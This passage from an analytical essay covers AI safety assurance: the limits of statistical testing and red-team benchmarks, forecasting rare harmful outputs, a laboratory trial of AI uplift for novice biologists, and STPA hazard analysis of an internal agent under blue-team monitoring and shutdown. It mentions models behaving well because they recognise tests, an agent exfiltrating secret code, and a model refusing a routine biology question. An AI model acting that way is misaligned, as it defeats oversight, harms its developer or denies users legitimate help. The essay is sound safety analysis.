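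Butler and Finelli (1993) did a similar calculation at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If the probability of failure is one in a billion for a ten-hour flight, testers should expect to wait about 1.14 million years for the first failure with one unit, or 114 years with 10,000. Budgets rarely allow more than ten units. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends probabilistic testing but acknowledges how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way.

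According to Littlewood and Strigini, for an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for *t*₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of getting through the next 1,000. To be much more confident than that, the observer needs strong reasons that do not come from the test.

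Finding and fixing faults doesn't solve the problem, because the frequent faults turn up first, leaving the rare ones. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system that, by its 40th failure, had been tested for 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure. By the 130th failure, the ratio had risen to 70. Each repair can also introduce a new fault, and only further testing would rule that out.

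A developer's good record adds little confidence in its next model. If an observer knows only that a method succeeded in all *n* previous uses, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it succeeds next time at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). A company that had released ten models without a disaster could claim an 11/12 chance, or about 92 percent, that the eleventh would also avoid one. Even that assumes the eleventh model resembles the first ten, which is doubtful if the company built it to be more capable.

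Testing before flight did not establish aviation's low failure rates. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler cite a British regulator's admission that nobody could fully verify the software of the Airbus A320, though the aircraft was certified anyway. Some complex systems have proved extremely reliable, but people know this from statistics gathered over long use.

An AI service with a billion weekly users would receive 10 billion requests a week if each user sent ten, which is an assumed figure. To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one response a week is harmful, testers would need to run 30 billion tests without a harmful response, equal to three weeks of the service's traffic. With a more realistic 100,000 such tests, the upper bound on the rate of harmful responses would be 3 in 100,000, so the service could still produce 300,000 harmful responses a week.

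The calculation is slightly less discouraging for AI than for aircraft. Butler and Finelli found that if a system receives only one input a month in use, but testers can run an input every tenth of a second, the expected testing time drops from a million years to 16 days. Developers can likewise run chatbot requests in parallel and much faster than users send them. Somebody still has to judge every answer, though, and Butler and Finelli warn that checking an output often takes longer than producing it. One harmful response is also seldom a catastrophe, so the tolerable rate, which is discussed in step 4, could be far above one in a billion.

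In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026), who works for the security vendor APIsec, applies this reasoning to existing benchmarks. AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful prompts, is large enough to rule out a harm rate of 1 percent, which takes 299 prompts. For rarer harms, a clean result provides almost no evidence, because a model that gives a harmful answer once in a thousand prompts is 0.77 times as likely to pass all 520 as a model that does so half as often. Kaur concludes that current benchmarks are adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

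Skilled attackers can test a model better than a bigger benchmark can. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a red-teaming campaign would break an unsafe model 90 percent of the time and a safe one 10 percent of the time. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence about a one-in-a-thousand harm. The two percentages are hard to know because testers would have to try the campaign on models they already knew to be safe or unsafe.

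### Why AI tests are not independent trials

Everything above assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. AI tests depart from these assumptions in several ways, most of which make a clean record look better than it is.

Many prompts are variations on one another. Suppose a benchmark's 1,000 prompts come from 20 templates with 50 wordings each, and a model either resists every wording of a template or fails on all of them. The benchmark then provides only 20 independent trials rather than 1,000, and if the model never fails, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 14 percent instead of 0.3 percent.

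Developers' published results can be hard to convert into a number of trials. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines reported results at or near zero. OpenAI's result came from repeated runs of a single task. Anthropic counted tasks, with up to 30 attempts at each, and Google's Gemini report allowed between 5 and 30 attempts depending on the challenge's difficulty. None of these counts can be used directly as *n* in the 3/*n* formula. The audit looked at one selected result per developer, so it doesn't show how common this kind of reporting is.

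The people who use a model also differ from the people who test it. Littlewood and Strigini stress that test cases must be statistically representative of use, and that a program's reliability can vary greatly between users. Someone who wants to misuse a model will search for inputs that testers missed and share the ones that work.

Models' ability to recognise tests also undermines the independence of test results. If a model behaves well because it has noticed a test, a thousand clean results have a common cause and provide little more evidence than one would. Kaur notes that adding further kinds of test would not help much, because the model's single policy for tests limits how much they can reveal in total.

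Better statistics can relax some assumptions but not all. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives a method for bounding the chance that the next input will produce a failure nobody has seen before. Testers can stop once the bound falls below a threshold they chose in advance. This improves on counting failures of a known type, but the basic method still requires independent inputs from one fixed distribution. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) derives similar bounds for agents on multi-step tasks. It warns that the bounds hold only under modelling assumptions that audits do not test, and that people may misuse them as unconditional safety claims.

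### Extrapolating to behaviour too rare to observe

Testers who cannot run billions of tests may still be able to run a few thousand and extrapolate. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, start from the fact that a model can answer the same query differently each time. A query that the model refuses once may therefore still have a small probability of producing a harmful answer. They call this the query's elicitation probability, and testers can estimate it even when a single try produces no harmful answer.

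Most of the danger often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. The method forecasts how high these will go as the number of queries grows:

1. For each test query, estimate the elicitation probability *p* and convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
2. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log(1/*n*) = *a*ψₙ + *b*, where ψₙ is the score that one query in *n* exceeds.
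3. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in deployment, and convert the score back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of rare extremes such as record floods. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume that elicitation scores follow the Gumbel pattern, which makes the line approximately straight for the highest scores.

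They tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst query among 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all settings the figure was 72 percent, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold. Underestimates matter most here because they give a developer false confidence. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method.

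A forecast that is often off by a factor of ten can still be useful if the alternative is a clean test record that provides no information. But Jones and colleagues tested the method only up to a thousandfold increase in queries. Going from 1,000 test queries to the ten billion weekly requests in the example above would be a ten-millionfold increase, and the line might bend within that range. They also assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, and acknowledge that attackers may adapt. The method therefore replaces some testing with an assumption about the shape of the tail, but it doesn't solve the problem of getting representative test inputs.

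Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the computation needed to measure the individual probabilities. They sent 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely response was harmful for 1.6 percent of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 responses to each request, 74 percent of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

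To avoid taking 10,000 samples every time, the researchers alter the model's internal activations so that it misbehaves more often, sample from that version, and weight each answer to correct for the change. Suppose the altered model gives a certain harmful answer half the time and the original gives it once in 10,000. Each occurrence then counts as 1/5,000 of a failure, so the average equals the original model's rate. This method, called importance sampling, matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

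They also found that innocent rewording of a request could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, so even an exact figure for one wording is a poor guide to what users will encounter. Angell and colleagues respond by estimating the risk for a set of requests and using extreme value theory to predict the average and worst-case risk for requests the model has not yet received. This method again relies on the new requests being like the old ones.

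### Guaranteed Safe AI: replacing tests with proof

A proof can cover every input, and even a partial proof can reduce the testing needed. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) considers a program that analysts have proved correct on all but a fraction *w* of its inputs. Testers then need to sample only the remaining inputs, which reduces the number of tests by a factor of 1/*w*. If the proof covers all but one input in a million, the three billion tests required for a one-in-a-billion target fall to 3,000.

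The most ambitious attempt to do this for AI is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues. They propose a family of approaches with three components. A safety specification describes mathematically which effects on the world are acceptable. A world model describes how the AI system's actions affect the world. A verifier checks that the system satisfies the specification, given the world model. The British research funder ARIA (the Advanced Research and Invention Agency) has backed this idea through its Safeguarded AI programme.

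Its proponents consider the strategy promising and underexplored. The limits of testing support their view, because no feasible number of tests can establish a one-in-a-billion failure rate, whereas a proof does not depend on the number of tests. Bloomfield and Rushby also accept that a proof is stronger in principle than statistical testing, once its assumptions are secure. They compare this to answering the fear that a civil nuclear reactor might explode like a bomb. Showing that the core contains too little fissile material is much more convincing than calculating that an explosion is unlikely.

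They criticize Guaranteed Safe AI for covering only three of the eight steps: the environment, the safety requirements and verification. It leaves out hazard analysis, requirements validation and the assurance case, which they regard as the most important, difficult and failure-prone. They accept that the missing steps may be implicit but think each needs explicit attention.

If Boeing had had a perfect verifier but a world model in which the angle sensor was always accurate, MCAS would have passed verification. Littlewood and Strigini made the same point about proofs in 1993, writing that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, not to the product in the real world. They thought proofs might eventually give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that no such problems existed yet.

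A defender of the approach could reply that writing down the world model at least lets outsiders inspect it. If Boeing had written one, an engineer reading it might have asked what happens when the sensor is wrong, whereas nobody can check for such a gap by reading a network's billions of parameters. This reply seems right to me for confined systems such as a robot in a cage, where the model has little to describe. For a chatbot with a billion users, the model would have to describe what people do with its answers, and it is hard to see how anyone would validate that.

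So proof looks most useful where the thing to be proved is simple. Bloomfield and Rushby's seventh step allows the verifier to be a guard that operates while the system runs. Engineers could then prove that the guard never lets through a payment above the limit, without proving anything about the model that requests the payments.

### Whether aviation's methods suit AI at all

A more general objection is that most of these practices will not transfer. Checklists work in aviation because people understand flying well enough to know what belongs on the list. Most AI research isn't understood that well. If an organisation imports an expensive practice that doesn't fit its work, its staff will tend to follow it mechanically and then start skipping steps. When nothing bad happens, skipping steps becomes normal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in her study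 of the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. The organisation could end up less safe than before, because having the practice makes it more confident than it should be.

This objection is persuasive against adopting aviation's numerical targets. A developer that announced a target of one failure in a billion but couldn't show that it had met the target would have copied only the appearance of aviation safety. The objection is weaker against practices that don't require anyone to understand the machine. For example, airlines learned from accidents in which a captain was making a mistake and the other crew members were too timid to point it out, and they now train crews to speak up. A junior researcher with doubts about a release is in a similar position to those crew members.

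The eight steps also differ from a checklist because, as Bloomfield and Rushby emphasise, hazard analysis and requirements validation depend on human skill and experience. A developer that attempted the steps honestly would learn something even where it failed. For example, if it could not complete step 1 because it didn't know who would use the model, it could record that and restrict the model's use until it knew.

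*Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) supports a middle position. Bosch and colleagues interviewed 18 senior practitioners, in fields from banking to defence, about using generative AI in software. One, an architect of driver-assistance systems, works to a target of one failure per hundred million hours. Another treats the AI as a brilliant junior engineer whose work needs constant checking. They conclude that assurance should fit the field and the authority the organisation gives the AI, and that more assurance is not inherently better. Their evidence comes from companies that use AI models, not from those that train the most capable ones, so it applies only indirectly to frontier developers.

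The 737 MAX somewhat supports the objection, because Boeing worked in the industry that developed this process and still put MCAS into service. A developer that adopts the eight steps will need people who can find the missing hazard in step 5, and managers who will delay a release when they do.

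## A laboratory trial with novices: measuring a biological threat

A hazard analysis for biological weapons has to estimate how much an AI system would help someone who wants to do harm, whereas one for an autopilot assumes trained pilots who want to land safely. Most of the evidence on biological weapons comes from written questions, but in the summer of 2025 the research non-profit Active Site put 153 novices in a laboratory and watched how far they got.

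### The chain from intention to harm

A biological attack can succeed only if someone intends mass harm, knows what to make and how to make it, gets hold of materials and equipment, has the hands-on skill to do the work, and releases the result effectively.

The first links explain much of why such attacks are rare. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes the researcher David Manheim, who thinks the first question about terrorism is why there is so little of it. Most people don't want to commit it, and those who do rarely have deep biological expertise. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries that AI could give that expertise to malicious people of average ability.

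How much a model's help matters depends on how many steps it improves. Olvera points out in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that seven steps with a 50 percent chance of working each give less than a 1 percent chance overall. If a model raised two of the steps to 70 percent, the overall chance would be only about 1.5 percent. If it raised all seven to 70 percent, the overall chance would be about 8 percent. Olvera thinks that AI helps mainly with research and planning, and that most of the remaining steps are manual.

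Written tests mostly assess the knowledge link. The best known is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 troubleshooting questions from the non-profit SecureBio. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that three dozen leading experts averaged 22 percent on portions of the test, while recent models working alone scored between 55 and 61 percent. Novices who used models scored 28 percent, which is higher than the experts' average but only about half of what the models scored alone.

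Uplift is how much better people do with an AI system than with the tools they already had, and on written work it can be large. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of problems, with up to 13 hours for some. (An LLM is a large language model, and "in silico" means on a computer.) Novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87). But the study didn't test laboratory work, such as keeping a cell culture alive. The trial team's summary, Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, compares such tests to memorising a driver's manual, which doesn't necessarily predict how someone will drive.

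### A clinical trial without patients

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Seventy-seven could use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and 76 could use only the internet. The models ran without their safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous exchanges), so the trial measured how much the models helped rather than how well those safeguards worked.

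The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, between June and August 2025. They worked alone in an equipped laboratory, with objectives but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring a quantity of RNA. The middle three tasks model the core steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. Hong and colleagues chose low-risk materials and kept the tasks separate so that no participant's combined results would be dangerous.

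The rest of the design follows clinical trials. Participants were assigned to groups at random because more able or motivated people might otherwise have chosen to use the models, and their success would have looked like uplift. An independent statistician made the draw from a public source of random numbers at times fixed in advance, so outsiders can verify it. The internet-only group was the control, needed to interpret the model group's results because nobody knew how many novices could succeed without a model. Participants knew which group they were in, but couriers mixed the two groups' samples so that the people assessing them didn't know which group each sample came from.

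Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues also registered their primary endpoint, the one result by which they would judge the trial. This was the share of participants who completed all three core tasks. Choosing the endpoint in advance prevents researchers from searching through many results and reporting the most striking. If the models had no effect and a team ran four independent tests, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the team would still have about a 19 percent chance of at least one "significant" finding.

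Hong and colleagues did change two details of their plan. They lowered the threshold for success at virus production after the sessions had ended. They also replaced the planned statistical test with one better suited to small numbers. They made both changes before learning who was in which group, and disclosed them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, helped fund the trial and was consulted on its design, but had no authority over it.

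### What happened in the laboratory

Of the 153 people, four with models and five without them completed the core tasks. Nine successes is a small number on which to base any conclusion.

| Result | With models | Internet only | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks (primary endpoint) | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.759 |
| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% | 0.329 |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% | 0.059 |
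| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% | 0.752 |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% | 0.192 |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 0.290 |

The P value is the chance of a result at least this favourable to the models if they made no difference. By convention, researchers call a result significant when its P value is below 0.05, and none of these results meets that threshold.

The difference in growing cells came close to statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80 percent succeeded with models and 63 percent without, and the P value fell to 0.025. However, randomisation balances the groups as they were assigned, and the people who stayed to the end may no longer be comparable. Hong and colleagues also tested several tasks without adjusting for multiple comparisons. I would treat the result as a good lead for the next trial.

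The model group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the steps within a task build on each other. Anyone who reaches the fourth step has already passed the third, so a small early lead tends to persist.

The table also gives a reason to be careful about multiplying the success rates of successive steps. In the internet group, 12 percent produced the virus, which required growing cells first, and 18 percent assembled the DNA. If these successes were unrelated, about 2 percent would have completed every task. The actual figure was 6.6 percent, or five people. That is too few for a firm conclusion, but it makes sense that people who are good at one laboratory task would be good at others. Multiplying the average rates therefore understates what the most capable people, who matter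 most in a threat assessment, can do.

### The later estimate of 1.4 times

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together, allowing for differences in task difficulty and participants' skill. They estimated that AI assistance made success at a "typical" task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability that the models helped at all at 85.5 percent. For the core sequence, they estimated that assistance made success 1.32 times as likely.

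This is a sensible way to get more out of the data, but it is a post-hoc analysis, designed after the researchers had seen the results. Clinical researchers give such analyses less weight because people who know the results can choose, even unintentionally, a method that gives an interesting answer. Hong and colleagues reduced this risk by comparing several versions of the statistical model, which gave broadly similar pooled estimates. Even so, the interval includes both no effect and harm, and the figure for a "typical" task assumes that these five tasks are typical. The estimate is most useful for planning another trial.

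### How many people it would have taken

A trial's power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if that effect is real. For two groups with success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of people needed in each group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5 percent false alarm rate, and the 0.84 to 80 percent power. Suppose that models double the success rate from 6.6 to 13.2 percent. The part in square brackets is then about 0.176, and the gap squared is about 0.0044:

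n ≈ 7.84 × 0.176 / 0.0044 ≈ 320

So detecting a doubling takes roughly 320 people per arm, about four times as many as took part. Hong and colleagues tested only for improvement, not for harm, which lowers the critical value from 1.96 to 1.645 and the requirement to about 250 per arm, but the trial was still far too small.

Hong and colleagues expected 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the model group to succeed, and about 75 people per arm is enough to detect a difference that large with 90 percent power. The tasks turned out to be much harder for novices than they had expected from pilot tests and experts' advice. Using the internet group's observed success rate of 6.6 percent, they calculate 36 percent power to detect a doubling of the odds, which would have raised success to about 12 percent. A trial like this would miss an effect of that size nearly two times in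 three.

The 95 percent interval for the ratio of the success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting novices' success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it. The finding of "no significant difference" therefore does not show that the models had no effect.

The trial does, however, count against the large gains that experts and skilled forecasters expected. They had predicted success rates of 12 percent without models and 27 percent with them, a gain of 15 percentage points, but the interval for the actual difference extends only to 6.9 points. The predicted ratio of 2.25 still lies within the interval for the actual ratio, because when hardly anyone succeeds unaided, even doubling the success rate adds only a few points. Whether those few points matter depends on how many people would try and how much harm each success could do, which are questions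 for a risk estimate rather than a laboratory trial.

The experiment also left out most of the chain. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one project. The virus was simpler to make than influenza, as Olvera notes, and the experiment did not test release. A real actor would face obstacles that the participants did not, but could also have more than eight weeks, work in the evenings and ask other people for help.

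### Poor hands or bad advice?

The result conflicts with the written tests, and the reason affects how much later models might help novices. One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and struggle to put into words. Some of the evidence supports this. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what a healthy culture looks like. If a lack of tacit knowledge is the main barrier, a model that writes better answers might not help much.

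The other explanation is that the models' advice was wrong. Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, told the Hindustan Times that the models often produced plausible but incorrect answers quickly. Hong and colleagues found that this was a particular problem in DNA assembly, where participants with models requested materials sooner but were no more likely to request the right ones. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers at SecureBio and the think tank RAND, published *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, an analysis of the participants' conversations with the models. They report that incorrect advice was frequent, so a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. They also report that 2026 models give more accurate advice.

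I find this the most worrying evidence about the trial, because better models remove barriers like bad advice. Assembling DNA was the only task at which the model group did worse, and participants who failed it also failed the primary endpoint. A repeat with current models could therefore have quite different results, even if the novices were no better at handling lab work.

Some biologists also doubt that inexperience was ever much protection. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports their argument, since 55 percent of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher, more than Hong and colleagues had anticipated. The results for the full sequence support it less, because about 94 percent of participants failed to complete it.

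### A result about models that have been replaced

The last session was on 22 August 2025, and the paper is dated 18 February 2026. Participants started with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. They had GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks and Claude Opus 4.1 for only the last few days. By November 2026, OpenAI was comparing GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol.

It made that comparison on a new benchmark of 100 routine laboratory tasks, described in OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*. The benchmark tests whether an AI agent can interpret raw experimental data, including the ambiguous images and failed experiments of ordinary work. This is closer to laboratory work than a written exam is, but it cannot measure what a novice would do with the agent's answer. No comparable trial of novices with 2026 models seems to have been published. The 2025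 trial remains the best evidence of its kind, although it used models that few people would now choose.

### Deciding before the evidence arrives

Developers have taken precautions without waiting for trials. In July 2025, while the participants were still at work, OpenAI launched its ChatGPT agent and treated it as "High" in biology under its safety framework. A model reaches that level if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this, but applied the rating and the associated safeguards as a precaution. Bengio and colleagues report that other companies took similar precautions that year.

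Anthropic has two thresholds, CB-1 for help with known chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. In 2026 it concluded that its models reach CB-1 but not CB-2. The 2025 trial could inform the CB-1 judgement but provides almost no evidence about CB-2. Assessing CB-2 would require studying experts doing original work. Luca Righetti, another senior author of the trial, writes in a post for METR (2026) that such studies will be substantially harder. Expert teams are difficult to recruit, success at novel research is difficult to define, and the work needs closer oversight.

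Under a precautionary rule, a company adds safeguards unless the evidence rules out serious help. The trial could not have exempted OpenAI from this requirement, because its interval includes more than a doubling. A company that waited for proof of uplift could cite the same results as a reason not to add safeguards. These decisions therefore depended more on the choice of who bears the burden of proof than on any measurement.

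Precautions can also hinder legitimate work. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) describes putting a routine question about preparing clinical samples to six models. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while Claude Opus 5 and four open-weight models, which anyone can download, answered. The molecular biologist who wrote the question gave the best open-weight answers 85 percent and Opus 5's answer 75 percent. One question marked by one person is only an anecdote, but it illustrates how a refusal may inconvenience a scientist while leaving anyone with worse intentions free to ask another model.

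### Are trials too slow and too narrow?

One objection is that a trial like this cannot guide a release. Companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and deploying it, and METR counts four new frontier models that appeared during the eight weeks of sessions. Four people had already spent more than a year preparing the trial. Tests of hacking ability, by contrast, can run on computers without recruiting novices. The trial also covered only one kind of actor and a few steps in the chain.

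Righetti accepts that a trial for every release is infeasible, so he proposes running one about every six months alongside the quicker tests. Companies would still use benchmarks for each model, and the trials would show how far a benchmark score translates into help for real people. He also argues that skilled staff, particularly people who can run the operation, are scarcer than money. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with $2.9 million for one leading biology benchmark and an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test. Most of the trial's cost is fixed, so adding another model is cheap.

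Some public money is now available for this kind of work. The UK's new AI Biosecurity Lab has £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. That budget would cover even a trial several times the size of Active Site's.

I think the reply makes a good case for repeating the trial, although one trial gives only a single point for calibrating the benchmarks. Not every repeat would need to be enormous. Righetti gives 15 percentage points as an example of a larger uplift that a future trial might find. By the formula above, detecting a rise from 6.6 to 21.6 percent takes about 80 people per arm, roughly the size of the original. A twice-yearly trial on that scale could therefore detect large changes, though it would still miss a doubling more than half the time.

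Righetti acknowledges that the plan works only if a company can act on a bad result. He wants safeguards built and tested before a trial shows that they are needed, since developing them can take months. He also limits the proposal to releases that are at least partly reversible. After a bad result, a company can tighten the safeguards on a model it runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so the evidence for open-weight models has to come before release.

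## Finding hazards before they occur: STPA applied to an AI agent

Active Site could design a trial around novices making a virus because developers had already listed biological weapons as a danger. If nobody has listed a hazard, nobody will design a trial, evaluation or safeguard for it, and clean results on existing tests will not reveal the omission.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) reviews how developers drew up their lists. At the time, their safety frameworks mentioned workshops and exercises with experts, internal discussions and expert forecasting, but no systematic method. A workshop may well produce a good list, but it usually leaves no record of which parts of the system the participants considered, so nobody can tell afterwards what they missed. Hazard analysis, one of the eight steps for the autopilot, is meant to leave that record.

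### Parts, deviations and decisions

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list a system's components, work out how each could fail, and trace the effects. On the lift, they would notice that a door contact can stick, making the controller treat an open door as shut.

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which comes from the chemical industry, starts from what the designers intended. A team goes through the design and applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" to each step or quantity. Applying "more" to the lift's speed leads them to consider a car that descends too fast, and therefore the emergency brake.

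Nancy Leveson of MIT developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) with John Thomas, building on her view that accidents come from inadequate control. Analysts start with the decisions that a person or a program can make, and work out when each resulting command would be unsafe. For example, a lift's controller might open the doors between floors when a passenger presses the button. This can happen even when every part works, if nobody specified that the controller should check the car's position first.

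FMEA is weakest when nothing has broken, as in this last case. *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA* (2025), a study of electric aircraft that take off vertically, groups FMEA and HAZOP with methods that treat an accident as a linear chain of events, and warns that they may overlook unsafe interactions between components. STPA is closer to HAZOP than this grouping suggests, because it has its own short list of prompts that work much like guide words. The main difference is that analysts apply STPA's prompts to decisions, including managers' decisions.

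### An agent with access to secret code

Mylius demonstrated STPA on a scenario that Korbak and colleagues had published earlier in 2025. In it, an AI company uses an agent internally to run experiments on sensitive code. The agent can read and write files in the company's repository and browse the web, and nobody knows how far to trust it.

In the first stage, the analyst lists the *losses*, meaning outcomes that stakeholders find unacceptable. Mylius lists six, all of them losses to the AI company, and follows one, the unauthorised loss of intellectual property. He notes that a full analysis might add others, such as harm to national security. The analyst traces everything in the later stages back to this list, so a loss that is missing from it will never lead the analyst to a hazard.

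The analyst then lists the *hazards*. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss if conditions around the system are bad enough. Mylius takes eighteen hazards from a threat model and concentrates on one, in which the agent transmits sensitive data to outsiders. Negating this hazard gives the constraint that the agent must not do so.

Defining a hazard as a state is useful because a state can last, which gives people time to end it. In a 2024 USENIX article, Google engineers described a case from 2021 involving an automated tool that reduced the computing quota of any service that seemed to use less than its allocation. Because of faulty usage data, the tool scheduled a cut that would leave a critical service with far less than it needed. This hazardous state lasted several weeks because the tool delayed the cut so that somebody could intervene, but it notified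 nobody, and the cut caused a significant outage.

Mylius's hazard leaves much less time to act, since data is already leaving when it begins. It might be better to define the hazard as an earlier state, such as the agent having access to secret code and an unrestricted internet connection at once. The company could look for that state before any data moved.

The second stage is the *control structure*, a diagram of who or what controls what. Mylius's diagram covers fourteen entities, including the developer who uses the agent, the software that routes its tasks, a human auditor, and the "blue team" that runs the safeguards. Each control loop has a controller, the process it controls, the commands it gives, and the feedback it receives. For the shutdown decision, the blue team is the controller and the deployment is the process. The command is to shut down, and the feedback is whatever the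 team learns about the agent's activity. STPA calls the blue team's belief about the state of the deployment its process model. If that belief is wrong, a competent team can give the wrong command.

### Four ways for a shutdown to go wrong

In the third stage, the analyst identifies which commands are *unsafe control actions*, meaning that they lead to a hazard in a particular context. A command can be unsafe in only four ways.

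| How the command is unsafe | What Mylius derives for the shutdown | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The blue team does not shut down when data is leaving | Code keeps leaving |
| Given wrongly | The blue team shuts down when no data has left | Research stops for nothing |
| Given at the wrong time | The blue team delays the shutdown after an attempt to remove data | Code leaves during the delay |
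| Given for the wrong duration | The shutdown continues after staff have investigated and fixed the problem | Research stays stopped |

Two of the four concern shutting down too readily, so a company can't make the decision safe by telling the team to shut down whenever it is in doubt. A team that stops work for false alarms every week will soon come under pressure to ignore them.

Mylius links the delayed shutdown to twelve of his eighteen hazards, which is a reason to examine it early. He numbers at least 24 commands, so asking the four questions about each one gives at least 96 cells to fill in. Many of the answers will be uninteresting, but a reviewer can see which cells the analyst left blank and ask about them, which isn't possible with notes from a workshop.

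### One scenario, and the requirement that follows

The fourth stage explains why somebody would give an unsafe command. These explanations are *loss scenarios*. In Mylius's scenario for the delay, the blue team detects an attempt to remove data, but holds off because the company is under competitive pressure to finish important research. The agent carries on under closer monitoring, and the code gets out. He gives four causes:

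- The company's goal of rapid research conflicts with its security rules.
- The blue team wrongly believes that closer monitoring is enough.
- Security staff lack the authority to enforce a shutdown against research managers.
- Decision-makers underestimate the cost of losing the code compared with the cost of a delay.

No component has failed in this scenario, and a better detector would not help, because the team already knows about the attempt.

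Mylius does not write out the resulting requirement, but the causes largely determine it. The blue team member on duty must be able to stop the deployment without a research manager's approval. Continuing the deployment with closer monitoring must not be an option. Someone outside research management should authorise the restart using a list of checks written in advance, which also guards against a shutdown that lasts too long.

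The requirement also needs a deadline, since the unsafe action is a delay. Suppose the secret code takes up 50 gigabytes and can be copied out at 100 megabits a second (both figures are invented). All of it would be gone in about 67 minutes, so a two-hour meeting about whether to stop would end too late. A shutdown within ten minutes would still lose 7.5 gigabytes, or 15 percent. If the most valuable idea fits in one small file, no realistic deadline will protect it, and the company needs a control that blocks the transfer instead.

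The company could test the requirement with an unannounced drill. If the agent is still running after ten minutes, the company has failed, whatever its policy promises. (OpenAI's pause rules, which come up later with the Hugging Face incident, concern a similar decision.)

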